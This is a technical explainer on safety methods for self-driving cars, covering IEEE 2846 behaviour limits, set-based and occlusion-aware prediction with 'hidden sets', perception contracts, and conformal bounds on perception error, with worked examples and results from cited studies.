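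For serious errors, the method relies on a majority vote of three sensing systems. If each system misses a danger with probability p and reports a false danger with probability p, the chance that the majority makes either mistake is at most 6·c·p², where c is how many times more often two systems fail together than they would by chance. With p at one in 100,000 per hour and c = 1, the bound is 0.6 failures per billion hours, so each system needs only around 100,000 hours of testing instead of a billion. The argument depends heavily on c. If two systems fail together a thousand times more often than by chance, the bound rises to 600 failures per billion hours.

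### What the standard IEEE 2846 specifies

Engineers from several companies tried to agree on which limits a self-driving car must consider, and produced IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

The standard describes common situations and lists the quantities that need a limit in each. When the ego vehicle follows another vehicle, the requirement is

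braking of the vehicle ahead ≤ β_max

For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes maximum speed, how quickly the pedestrian can change direction, and response time. The standard does not set the values, so a developer could follow it with a β_max of either 7 or 10 m/s², although this choice changes the safe distance in the example above by 8.6 m.

Regulators had set very few of these numbers when IEEE presented the standard in January 2022, and its overview lists only two precedents. A German regulation allows the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². United Nations rules for automated lane keeping count any braking by the system itself above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The Volvo's emergency stop in Tempe would fall within the German limit.

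A literature review that accompanies the standard reports measured maximum speeds for pedestrians of 1.8 m/s when walking, 4.0 m/s when jogging and 12.4 m/s when running. If a pedestrian may already be moving at top speed in any direction, the area they could reach within a second is 47 times larger at 12.4 m/s than at 1.8 m/s.

The standard also does not cover perception errors, which make set estimates necessary. On its web page, *WG*, the IEEE working group responsible for the standard lists perception and prediction errors as out of scope and says that the standard does not guarantee overall safety. A car can meet IEEE 2846 with reasonable limits and still apply them to an object whose speed it has measured wrongly.

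The working group has since published IEEE 3321, a guide to choosing and testing the values. In May 2026 it added an amendment, IEEE 2846a, which covers more situations and types of road user. According to IEEE (2026), the group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia.

### Limits loose enough to be true and tight enough to drive by

If the limits allow every physically possible motion, a self-driving car can hardly move in traffic. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021), a dissertation from the Technical University of Munich, gives the example of an oncoming car on a two-lane road. The oncoming car could physically swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at any moment, so the ego vehicle could never safely pass it. But if the ego vehicle predicts only the most likely behaviour, it may cause a collision when another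 road user does something less likely.

Koschi's method predicts every movement that is physically possible and allowed by traffic rules. It assumes that an oncoming car may brake hard or accelerate fully but will stay on its own side when the rules require it, and that a pedestrian may walk across the road but not run. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the software adjusts its prediction for them. Koschi tested the method in real vehicles, in situations that included pedestrians crossing illegally and taxis braking suddenly.

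The adjustment can begin only after the car observes the violation. When a child runs into the road, the child's true position can lie outside the predicted set for the first few moments, just when the car most needs to brake. To prevent this, the designer would have to assume that any pedestrian on the pavement might run, and the car would drive very slowly past all of them.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes an even stronger assumption about pedestrians. In one of its examples, a standing pedestrian may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and must then slow down at the same rate. The pedestrian covers 0.5 m, so the ego vehicle only has to stay outside a circle of that radius. A pedestrian who kept accelerating for two seconds would cover 4 m. The 0.5 m limit makes it possible to drive through a residential street, but it is based on what pedestrians ought to do, so it would be a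 poor reason to reject a detection of someone 2 m into the road.

Software can check detections against wide physical limits and plan with narrower limits based on traffic rules. If it also checked detections against the narrower limits, it would treat every illegal manoeuvre as a sensor error. It can widen the planning limits as soon as an accepted detection shows that someone has broken the rules.

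*SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a large language model chooses driving manoeuvres, similarly uses two predictions for different purposes. It uses the most likely paths of other vehicles to rule out manoeuvres that would break traffic rules, and a set-based prediction to rule out those that could lead to a collision. The guarantee against collisions covers only behaviour that fits the assumed rules and models.

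### Learning the sets from data

Recorded motion can replace some of these assumptions. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) looks for a small region that contains most recorded paths of human drivers, leaving out the outliers. This region is useful for predicting normal driving, but it could easily exclude a rare emergency stop. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) keeps its reachable sets small by using only recordings of pedestrians who behaved like the one now in view. If the software misjudges that behaviour, it selects the wrong recordings.

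Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*, add a guarantee about how often such a set will fail. Their method needs no motion model. It learns a box for each moment from recorded sequences of inputs (such as control commands) and sensor readings. The size and position of the boxes depend on the inputs so far. To find them, the method minimises

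total size of the sets + w · total amount by which recorded readings fall outside the boxes

Increasing w widens the boxes until they contain nearly every recording. The method then widens the boxes further to allow for sensor noise and converts them into sets of states.

The guarantee consists of a failure rate and a confidence level. With 99.99% confidence, for example, the chance that a new sequence leaves its sets at any moment, or that the sets exceed their stated size, is below a calculated bound. The bound depends on the number of recordings and on how many of them are needed to determine the boxes. Pantazis and Chong simulated a simple two-dimensional system using 500, 1,000 and 2,000 recorded sequences, and found that more recordings led to fewer failures and a tighter bound.

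The number of recorded sequences limits how strong the guarantee can be. At 99.99% confidence, the best bound on the failure rate that the paper's formula can give for 2,000 sequences is about 0.6%. If a sequence lasted 1.5 seconds and a car was tracking 30 objects, that rate would mean one failure roughly every eight seconds. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million sequences would take about 12 million recorded sequences, and more in practice, because this figure assumes that none of them was needed to determine the boxes.

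Three other conditions make the method hard to apply to road users:

- The sensors must together determine the whole state. If they measure position but not speed, the set of possible speeds has no limit, because the method has no motion model with which to infer speed from successive positions.
- The software must know the inputs. A self-driving car knows its own steering and braking commands, but not those of another driver.
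- New sequences must come from the same conditions as the recordings. A set learned on dry roads has no guarantee on ice, and the 99.99% confidence does not cover that change.

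## Reasoning about road users who may be hidden from view

Set-membership estimation starts with a detected road user and keeps every state that road user could be in. A self-driving car can apply the same method to road users it has never detected. It starts with every place it cannot see, then rules out the places that a road user could only have reached by crossing road the car saw was empty.

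*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions in which another vehicle blocked a Waymo car's view. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car in October 2023 and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, a stopped SUV hid a vehicle turning left in April 2024. The collision reports mention only minor injuries and assign no blame.

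### Assuming a vehicle behind every blind spot

The method in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) uses only the car's current view. It places one imaginary vehicle wherever the edge of that view crosses a lane that has right of way and leads into the car's path. The vehicle could be anywhere along that edge, moving at any speed up to a maximum, such as 110% of the speed limit. The planner may follow a path only if the car can still stop or escape safely whatever these vehicles do.

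*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) describes the method as assuming that an object may emerge at top speed at any moment. As soon as something blocks the view of a lane, the method treats the lane as possibly occupied, even if it was visible and empty a tenth of a second earlier, so the ego vehicle waits for traffic that cannot be there.

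### The hidden set

Gaspar Sánchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Foresee the Unseen*, give the car a memory of what it has seen. Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Share the Unseen*, restate the method with its formulas. For each lane, let F be the space that the car currently sees to be empty. The hidden set H contains every position in the lane where a road user could be:

H₀ = lane − F₀

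Hⱼ = R(Hⱼ₋₁) − Fⱼ

R(Hⱼ₋₁) is the set of positions reachable from the previous hidden set, and the minus sign removes the space now seen to be empty.

The set never leaves out a real road user if space that looks empty is empty, nobody exceeds the assumed maximum speed, and everyone moves only where and in the direction the model allows. Everywhere outside the previous hidden set was empty, so anyone present now must have come from that set, and they cannot be in space that is empty now.

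The space a visible car occupies also stays in the hidden set, because that space is not empty. If the car then drives behind a van, the set still covers it, even without a track or a learned memory of the car.

The method treats hidden road users as points, so it needs no assumptions about their shape. An earlier method, which Wang, Burger and Stiller (2021) describe in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, follows only the centre line of each lane, so it can count a lane as empty when a motorcycle is hidden at its edge. However, treating hidden road users as points means that even a gap too small for any vehicle counts as a possible hiding place.

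The set stores positions but not speeds, so the method assumes that a hidden vehicle can go from a standstill to its maximum speed instantly. It also assumes that vehicles can move forwards and sideways within their lane but not backwards, while pedestrians can move in any direction. These rules make the reachable set quick to calculate, because the program only has to expand the old set by the maximum speed times the elapsed time.

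### A side street behind a van

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a side street whose traffic has right of way. It sees that the first 12 m of the street, measured from the mouth, are empty. A van then blocks its view of the whole street. If hidden vehicles can travel at up to 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the nearest one after t seconds is at least

12 − 14·t

metres from the mouth.

| Time since the van blocked the view | Nearest possible car, with memory | Nearest possible car, without memory |
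|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m | At the mouth |
| 0.25 s | 8.5 m | At the mouth |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | At the mouth |
| 0.86 s | At the mouth | At the mouth |

If the ego vehicle is 4.5 m long and travelling at 8 m/s, it needs one second to clear a strip 3.5 m wide in front of the side street. Seeing 15 m of empty street would therefore be enough for it to go ahead, but 12 m would not quite be enough. Without memory, the planner could not go ahead, no matter how far up the street it had just seen.

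A brief glimpse past the van also helps. After 0.3 seconds, the hidden set begins 7.8 m from the mouth. If the van then moves and the ego vehicle sees that the first 10 m are empty, the set begins at 10 m. If the view is blocked again for half a second, the nearest possible car is 3 m from the mouth, instead of the 0.8 m it would be without the glimpse.

Remembering that a space was empty helps only for as long as a vehicle would need to drive through it. That is less than a second for 12 m and 3.6 seconds for 50 m. Memory therefore helps most when a passing vehicle briefly hides a long stretch of road, and it doesn't help when a building has hidden a street all along.

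### How much sooner the car can go

Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on intersections from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios. They report that it significantly shortened crossing times without reducing safety.

*Share the Unseen* describes one such intersection in more detail. In the simulation, the ego vehicle has to turn left and give way to other traffic, while a building and a passing vehicle limit its view. The test compared four planners:

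| Planner | Behaviour of the ego vehicle |
|---|---|
| No memory | Stopped completely |
| No memory, with a roadside sensor | Stopped completely |
| Memory | Slowed down |
| Memory, with a roadside sensor | Kept its target speed |

The planners without memory stopped because a car could have been hiding behind the passing vehicle. The roadside sensor did not help them, because the passing vehicle blocked its view of the same lane. With memory, the planner ruled out a hidden car there within 2.5 seconds of the start, but it still slowed down for the part of the road behind the building, which the roadside sensor could see.

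Messages from a roadside sensor arrive late, so the program has to allow for movement during the delay. It takes the area the sensor could not see at the time of measurement, expands it by the distance a vehicle could have travelled since, and keeps only the positions that are also in the car's own hidden set. In 0.3 seconds, a hidden vehicle travelling at 14 m/s could move up to 4.2 m into space that the sensor saw was empty.

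The researchers also tried the method with three trucks on a Scania test track. The ego vehicle, a tractor with a semitrailer, had to swing into the opposing lane to turn right. A moving construction truck hid part of that lane from both the ego vehicle and a parked truck that served as the roadside sensor. The program correctly classified the hidden part as still empty. The researchers did not measure how much time this saved in the test.

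### Turning the hidden set into a plan

A hidden set limits where the car can safely go, but the planner still has to choose a speed and a path. van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, turn the hidden set into a risk field. They divide the road into cells 0.2 m wide and give each cell in the hidden set a risk that falls off with distance d:

risk = a · exp(−d² / (2σ²))

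The height a is 110 for possible hidden road users and 1,300 for visible objects, and σ is 0.2 m and 0.36 m respectively. The planner adds up the risks along each path and weighs them against progress and comfort. It can enter the hidden set with a penalty, so a large blind spot need not stop the car, but it can't guarantee avoiding every possible hidden vehicle.

The simulations compared this planner with one that ignored hidden road users completely. Both drove at no more than 5 m/s.

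| Hidden road user | Planner that ignored hidden road users | Planner with the hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind a building | Braked late and missed the car by 0.2 m | Slowed to 1.5 m/s in advance and let the car pass |
| Pedestrian between parked cars | Swerved and missed the pedestrian by 0.3 m | Cut its speed by 65% before seeing the pedestrian, then stopped |
| Motorcycle behind a truck | Hit the motorcycle | Was already standing still when the motorcycle appeared 5.2 m away |

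In these tests, the hidden set made the car more cautious than a planner that ignores blind spots, as it should. The paper does not include a memoryless planner, so it cannot show how much unnecessary caution the memory removed. The pedestrian test also favoured the planner, because its assumed maximum walking speed of 0.84 m/s was exactly the simulated pedestrian's speed, although people can walk at up to 1.8 m/s.

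A planner can also avoid harsh braking by anticipating what it will be unable to see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* describes a simulation in which a car approaches the crest of a hill at about 14 m/s and its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. With braking of 5 m/s² and a short reaction delay, the car can stop within 15 m only if it has slowed to about 11 m/s. One version of the planner left the slowing to a separate safety check, which triggered emergency braking after two seconds whether or not there was a vehicle over the crest. The proposed planner looks several seconds ahead and slows down gently. It plans for the likely case that no vehicle appears, but accepts a plan only if the car could still stop for one.

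Zhang and Fisac make their planner less cautious by accounting for what the car will be able to see later. When overtaking a slow truck on an undivided road, a car can edge sideways to look along the oncoming lane while it still has time to pull back. Their planner accepts such a move if the car would see any hidden vehicle early enough to avoid it, even if that vehicle moved in the most dangerous way. *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) adds memory of occluded areas to a planner that estimates the risk from each hypothetical, or "phantom", road user.

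### A missed detection can remove a real vehicle

The main objection to all these methods is that they treat space as certainly empty if the sensors detect nothing there. As a result, a single missed detection can remove a road user from the hidden set, whereas most trackers keep an object through several missed detections.

Suppose the ego vehicle sees 50 m of the side street just before the van blocks its view. A car 8 m from the mouth is approaching at 10 m/s, but the sensors miss it in that last frame. The program removes the whole 50 m from the hidden set and calculates that nothing can reach the mouth for 3.6 seconds. The car arrives after 0.8 seconds. The memoryless method would have allowed for a car at the mouth as soon as the van blocked the view. Memory is useful because it rules out cars in space that recently appeared empty, which is also why a missed detection is dangerous here.

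An ordinary tracker running alongside as a backup might still have a track of the car, but only if the ego vehicle's sensors had detected it earlier.

Speeding causes a similar error. A car that starts just beyond the 12 m in the original example and travels at 20 m/s is 2 m from the mouth after half a second, but the hidden set begins 5 m from the mouth.

*Share the Unseen* explicitly assumes that the perception software counts space as empty only after enough measurements to remove all doubt. It relies on a separate filter to do this, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that filter.

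### What the Delft experiments found

*Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, a master's thesis by Theunisse (2024) at Delft University of Technology, tested the method of Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues with real sensor data. The ego vehicle, a small wheeled robot with a single-plane lidar, drove at 0.4 m/s through a model intersection with lanes 0.5 m wide, while two other robots acted as traffic.

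Theunisse tested a remedy that shrank the area the robot counted as visible. Theunisse measured how the lidar's errors varied with distance and the angle of the surface. While the robot drove, its program subtracted the average error plus two standard deviations from each measured distance. It also allowed for uncertainty in the robot's position and for the distance a hidden vehicle could travel while the computer processed a scan. The planner added margins around the robot's path because the robot did not follow its plans exactly.

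One experiment measured the smallest gap between two vehicles that the robot would use to cross.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for errors | 3.9 m | 2.7 m |
| Allowance for errors | 6.7 m | 4.7 m |

Memory reduced the required gap by about 30% in both cases. But the allowances increased the gap by more than memory reduced it, so the robot with both needed a larger gap than the robot with neither.

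Theunisse also ran six ordinary traffic scenarios, three times each. Without allowances, memory significantly shortened the crossing time in all six. With allowances, it did so in only three, and according to the thesis it can save 2.2 seconds. In those three, a departing vehicle hid the neighbouring lane for a long time after the robot had seen that the lane was empty. In one of the other three, the robot needed more space to merge, and while it waited, it could no longer be sure that the neighbouring lane was empty. In the remaining two, the allowances had shrunk the robot's view so much that the robot never gathered enough evidence to rule out a hidden vehicle.

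This problem was clearest when a car was parked near the intersection. In the hardest set-up without allowances, the robot with memory crossed in all seven runs, while the robot without memory never did. With all the allowances, both versions failed every run when the parked car was 0.3 m or less from the intersection, and both succeeded at 0.5 m. The robot could no longer see far enough past the parked car for memory to make a difference. When Theunisse removed only the allowances that shrank the view and put the parked car right at the intersection, the robot again succeeded in all seven runs with memory and in none without it.

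Planning too far ahead could also stop the robot. With a horizon of about ten seconds, it could not cross even an empty intersection. The lidar's range was set to 5 m, and a hidden vehicle just beyond it could cover that distance in 10.4 seconds at the assumed maximum speed of 0.48 m/s.

Shrinking the view protects against small errors in where the visible area ends, but not against missed vehicles. Theunisse reports that, very rarely, the lidar received no reflection from another robot. The program then removed the space the robot occupied, and did not restore it when the next scan detected the robot again. Theunisse says collisions are likely in such cases.

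Theunisse suggests adding any on-road lidar points back to the hidden set, but did not test this. Doing so would restore a missed vehicle as soon as the lidar detected it again, but would not help if a van hid the vehicle before then, as in the side-street example.

The system could also remove space from the hidden set only after several scans in a row have shown it to be empty. At ten scans a second, requiring three would prevent a single miss from deleting a vehicle, but the system would also ignore glimpses that last less than about 0.2 seconds. A miss that persisted through all three scans would still delete the vehicle. A second sensor of a different kind would protect better against persistent misses, for the same reason that Perception Simplex does not rely on one detector.

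### Searching for the most dangerous hidden vehicle

Past views of empty road can also help engineers test a planner. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (September 2026), Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri search for hidden road users that are consistent with everything the car has seen and would cause the car the most trouble.

The search has four steps:

1. The program places thousands of candidate vehicles and pedestrians in areas that are currently hidden, and gives each a range of possible speeds and past movements.
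2. It runs each candidate backwards through the earlier frames. It rejects a past movement if it would have taken the candidate through space seen to be empty, through a detected road user, off the permitted part of the map or beyond limits on its motion. It keeps a candidate if at least one past movement survives.
3. It moves the surviving candidates forwards and looks for legal paths that would hit the ego vehicle on its planned route.
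4. For each such path, it finds the ego vehicle's best response, scored on progress and comfort. It selects the hidden path that leaves the ego vehicle with the lowest score, then repeats the search against the improved plan.

Tan and colleagues applied this method to eight scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset. The table shows the average number of candidates that remained as the program checked more past frames. Each reduction is the average of the percentage reductions in the individual scenes.

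| Past frames checked | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Reduction in all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,392 | 343 | – |
| 5 | 3,155 | 311 | 7.19% |
| 10 | 2,993 | 289 | 12.13% |
| 20 | 2,777 | 268 | 18.45% |

Using 20 frames instead of 1 reduced the number of candidates by 4.57% to 35.44%, depending on the scene. The reduction was largest where the ego vehicle's movement revealed much of the hidden area, and smallest where the same places stayed hidden throughout. Pedestrian candidates fell by 21.67%, more than the 18.12% for vehicle candidates. A pedestrian moves slowly and must have been nearby a moment ago, while a vehicle could have come from further along a hidden road.

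These figures understate the total value of memory, because the comparison already includes one past frame. Even so, the longer history could not rule out about four fifths of the candidates, so past views narrow the possibilities but the car still needs to be cautious.

In six of the eight scenes, the search found a hidden vehicle that would hit the ego vehicle on its original route. In all six, the ego vehicle could avoid the collision by changing its plan. Its score fell from 100 to an average of 91.24, and to 84.71 in the worst case. The search found no collision in the other two scenes, but it tried only a limited number of paths, so a dangerous one may still exist.

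The test of past movements is limited in the same way. It can reject a real possibility because the program did not try the right past movement, whereas the recursive hidden set keeps every position that its assumptions allow. That risk is acceptable in a tool for finding difficult test cases, but the test would be unsafe as the only check in a moving car. The program also uses the list of detected road users to work out what was visible, so a missed truck would make both the truck's position and the space behind it look empty.

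A real car might not be able to avoid the six collisions classed as avoidable. The program computes the ego vehicle's response using the hidden vehicle's whole path, and its formulas allow the ego vehicle to respond before it can see the danger. A real car would have to start braking later, or slow down for a vehicle that might not exist.

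## Acting on the most dangerous state consistent with the detector's output

A planner that allows for the most dangerous vehicle that could be hidden from view may still use the detector's output for visible vehicles without correcting it. In fog, the detector might report a car at 30 m when it is at 20 m. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) extends worst-case planning to such errors. Its program estimates which true states could have produced the detector's output, selects the most dangerous one, and passes it to the controller in place of that output.

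### Perception contracts and their preimages

Miao and colleagues study a car that keeps its lane and follows one other car. Its perception software outputs the car's angle to the lane, its distance from the lane centre, and its distance to the car ahead. The car is unsafe if it leaves the lane or hits the car ahead.

Let h(x, e) be the software's output when the true state is x and the environment, such as fog, is e. A perception contract M gives a set of outputs M(x) for each state and must meet two conditions:

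- **Conformance:** For every relevant state and environment, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** Whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its response keeps the car in a set R of safe states.

Every state in R is safe and has at least one control action that leads to another state in R. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 1 m behind a stopped car, has not crashed yet, but its state is not in R because no action can prevent the crash.

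Engineers can use a contract in advance to prove that a controller tolerates the detector's errors. A moving car cannot look up M(x), because it does not know the true state x. It can, however, look up the preimage of an output y, which contains every state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

Suppose that in fog the detector's distances can be up to 4 m too short or 12 m too long. If it reports 30 m, the true distances consistent with that output range from 18 to 34 m, and the most dangerous is 18 m.

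Missed detections are harder to handle this way. If fog can hide a car at 15 m, the output "no car" is consistent with both an empty road and a car at 15 m. A planner that always assumed the car was there would brake whenever the detector reported nothing. It would need an earlier track or another sensor to avoid this.

### Learning the preimage

No one can specify a neural-network detector's errors exactly, so Miao and colleagues learn the preimage with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The program draws new weights for every query, so repeated queries with the same detector output give different estimates of the true state. These estimates form the learned preimage.

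Three hours of simulated driving on three roads in 20 kinds of weather produced about 5,000 pairs of a true state and the detector's output. Training used 80% of the pairs.

In principle, this approach can make the learned set too narrow. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the network's weights are, and more training data normally reduces that uncertainty without reducing the detector's own errors.

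*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes an earlier method that trains a network to output the set itself, as an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalises the network when the true value falls outside the ellipsoid. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because otherwise the network could succeed by always outputting one large enough to include everything.

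The method was tested on a real quadcopter that used a camera to find a landing pad. The ellipsoid did not contain the pad's true position in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. The quadcopter landed safely when it used the ellipsoids and failed when it relied on the camera's single estimate. But most of the camera error came from a timing mismatch with the indoor tracking system, which is probably easier to learn than the effects of fog.

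### Choosing the riskiest state

The program uses a risk function J to pick the riskiest state that is in both the preimage and R. J must rank states so that any action that keeps a riskier state in R also keeps a less risky one in R.

The proof that this keeps the car safe has five steps:

1. The true state starts in R.
2. Conformance guarantees that the true state is also in the preimage, so it is one of the candidates.
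3. The selected state is therefore at least as risky as the true state.
4. The controller is safe when perception is perfect, so its action would keep the selected state in R.
5. By the definition of risk, the same action keeps the true state in R, and the argument repeats at the next time step.

A suitable risk function is easy to find for following distance, because braking that is hard enough for a gap of 18 m is also hard enough for 25 m at the same speeds. Lane position is more difficult because there is danger on both sides. In one example, Miao and colleagues measure risk by distance from the lane centre. Suppose the preimage contains one state near the right edge of the lane and a slightly less risky one near the left edge. The program selects the state near the right edge and steers left, which takes the car out of its lane if it is actually near the left edge. The Zoox robotaxi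 in Las Vegas made a similar mistake when it planned for only one of two possible movements.

The risk function in the tests also ignores speed. For each of the three outputs, it divides a weight by the distance to the unsafe limit, then uses the largest result. A car 15 m ahead therefore counts as riskier than one 20 m ahead, even if the ego vehicle is closing on the first at 2 m/s and the second at 15 m/s.

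### The cruise-control tests

Miao and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a left curve, a right curve and a straight road, each with six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe with the real detectors. The researchers chose extreme fog and rain for the other 45, so this is not a normal failure rate.

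The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, or 73%, and the nine clear-weather scenarios stayed safe. The results differed greatly between the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 | 9 |

In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took an average of 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception, with a range of 1.0% to 5.2%. In clear weather, the increase averaged about 2.6%, so the correction slowed the car almost as much when it was not needed. Completion time also does not reflect brief overreactions. In one run, the car momentarily steered much harder than necessary because the learned set widened as the road began to curve more.

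The detectors were old by 2026 standards. YOLOv8n, which found the car ahead, is the smallest model in a 2023 series, and LaneNet, which found the lane, dates from 2018. A newer detector would probably fail in fewer of these scenarios. The method needs only a detector's outputs and the matching true states, so engineers could apply it to a newer detector by collecting new training data.

### Why 12 scenarios remained unsafe

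In the logs of all 12 failures, the true state was outside the learned set at some point. The second step of the proof fails when this happens. For example, if the car ahead is 19 m away but the learned set runs from 22 to 34 m, the controller brakes as if the car were 22 m away.

In test data from new scenarios, the learned set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far a measured rate can be from the real one. With 1,000 independent samples, the real rate would be at least 86.4%, with 99% confidence. Successive frames from one drive are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

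The 8.8% gap explains how failures were possible, but not why these 12 scenarios failed. One plotted run lasts at least 280 time steps, and 8.8% of 280 is about 25, so many of the 33 recovered runs probably also had moments when the set was wrong.

The effect of these misses depends on when they happen, how long they last and in which direction they go. A set of 18 to 28 m is wrong if the other car is at 30 m, but this error only makes the ego vehicle more cautious. The controller matters too, since the kinematic one succeeded in every scenario with the same detectors, roads and weather. Miao and colleagues do not report how often the true state left the set in the recovered runs, which would have shown how much each of these factors contributed.

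### What the previous state could add

The correction uses only the detector's current output. It could also use the previous state by intersecting the learned set with a set predicted from that state, as in set-membership estimation. The example below uses invented numbers because Miao and colleagues did not test this combination.

Suppose the learned set in the last frame put the car ahead at 26 to 28 m. The gap can shrink at no more than 10 m/s and grow at no more than 2 m/s, so a tenth of a second later it must be between 25 and 28.2 m. The detector now reports 30 m, and the learned set for that output is 18 to 34 m.

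| Information used | Possible gap | Braking needed if closing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Current output only | 18 to 34 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| Current output and last state | 25 to 28.2 m | 2.0 m/s² |

Using the previous state makes the set much smaller, so the car can brake more gently. But suppose the last frame's set was wrong, and the gap was actually 20 m and shrinking at 5 m/s. The gap is now 19.5 m, which is in the current set but not in the intersection. A single earlier mistake has removed the true state, and the program cannot detect this error because the intersection is not empty.

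The error can also last, even if every later learned set is correct. The near end of the predicted range moves closer by 1 m per frame while the real gap shrinks by 0.5 m per frame, so the estimated range may not include the true gap again until 1.2 seconds after the mistake, when only 14 m are left.

Intersecting sets over time is safe only if every set contains the true state. If each set has a 91.2% chance of containing it and the misses are independent, the chance that ten sets in a row all contain it is 40%.

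### Choosing the coverage with conformal prediction

Miao and colleagues could measure their set's coverage of 91.2%, but their method gave them no way to set it in advance. Conformal prediction does. The designer collects N past errors for which the true state is known, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

k = (N + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the accepted failure rate. With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th. If that error is 2.1 m, the set for each new estimate extends 2.1 m in every direction. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than 2.1 m is at least 95%.

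Unlike the chi-square gate, this method does not assume that errors follow a bell curve, but it does assume that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Errors from successive frames in the same patch of fog do not meet this condition. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about time series in general.

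Even a valid guarantee for each frame allows very different outcomes over a whole drive. With 95% coverage per frame, ten-second drives at ten frames a second could each contain five scattered misses, which the next frames would mostly correct. Or 19 drives out of 20 could contain no misses, while in the other the set is wrong in every frame. Persistent errors make the second pattern more likely, and it is far more dangerous.

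One solution is to require much higher coverage in each frame. Covering each of a drive's T frames with probability 1 − α/T is enough to cover all of them with probability at least 1 − α, even if the errors are related. For 100 frames and α = 0.05, each frame needs 99.95% coverage, which requires at least 1,999 calibration drives. Geng and colleagues also warn that sets produced this way are often too large to be practical.

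### Scoring whole drives

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, treat each complete run as a single sample. Its score is the largest error at any time step:

score = max( error₀, error₁, …, errorₜ )

The method then ranks the scores in the usual way. With probability at least 1 − α, every error in a new run stays within the chosen bound. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only whole runs have to be exchangeable. For α = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs.

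The intersection in the earlier example also depends on a guarantee of this kind. If every set in a run contains the true state and the motion limits hold, the intersections contain it too.

Jahanshahi and Chen demonstrated the method on a simulated vehicle that steered between round obstacles for five seconds using noisy position measurements. They ranked the scores of 500 runs and used the 476th as the bound, an error of 0.074. The program enlarged each obstacle by this bound plus a small allowance for the time between measurements. More than 95% of runs were safe.

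The calibration runs must use the same controller as the new runs, because the way the car drives affects which errors occur. The bound affects how the controller drives, so Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing.

The guarantee is still weak for road use. At 95%, one five-second run in 20 can exceed the bound, which averages one every 100 seconds. To allow only one in a million, the designer would need at least 999,999 calibration runs with known true states. The guarantee is also an average over all runs. If 5% of runs are in fog, the bound could fail in every one of them and still meet the 95% target.

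Using the largest error in a run also lets one difficult place set the bound for the whole route. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions, calculate a separate bound for each, and share the accepted failure rate among them. Their simulated one-tenth-scale racing car made most of its lidar errors near a corner. With separate bounds, they could verify a distance of about 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm for a method whose bounds vary with time.

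The benefit was larger in a simple hill-climbing simulation, where separate bounds made the predicted sets 21% smaller in total. However, the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, which is feasible before a system is deployed but not in a moving car.

### Actions that are safe for every possible state

The correction in the cruise-control tests acts on a single state, which can go wrong when there is danger on both sides. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a program, called a shield, that allows an action only if it is safe enough for every state in a conformal set. If the car could be near either edge of its lane, the shield blocks steering left and steering right, but may still allow driving straight on.

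Sometimes no action passes. The system is then stuck, and needs a fallback such as taking another reading, stopping or alerting a person.

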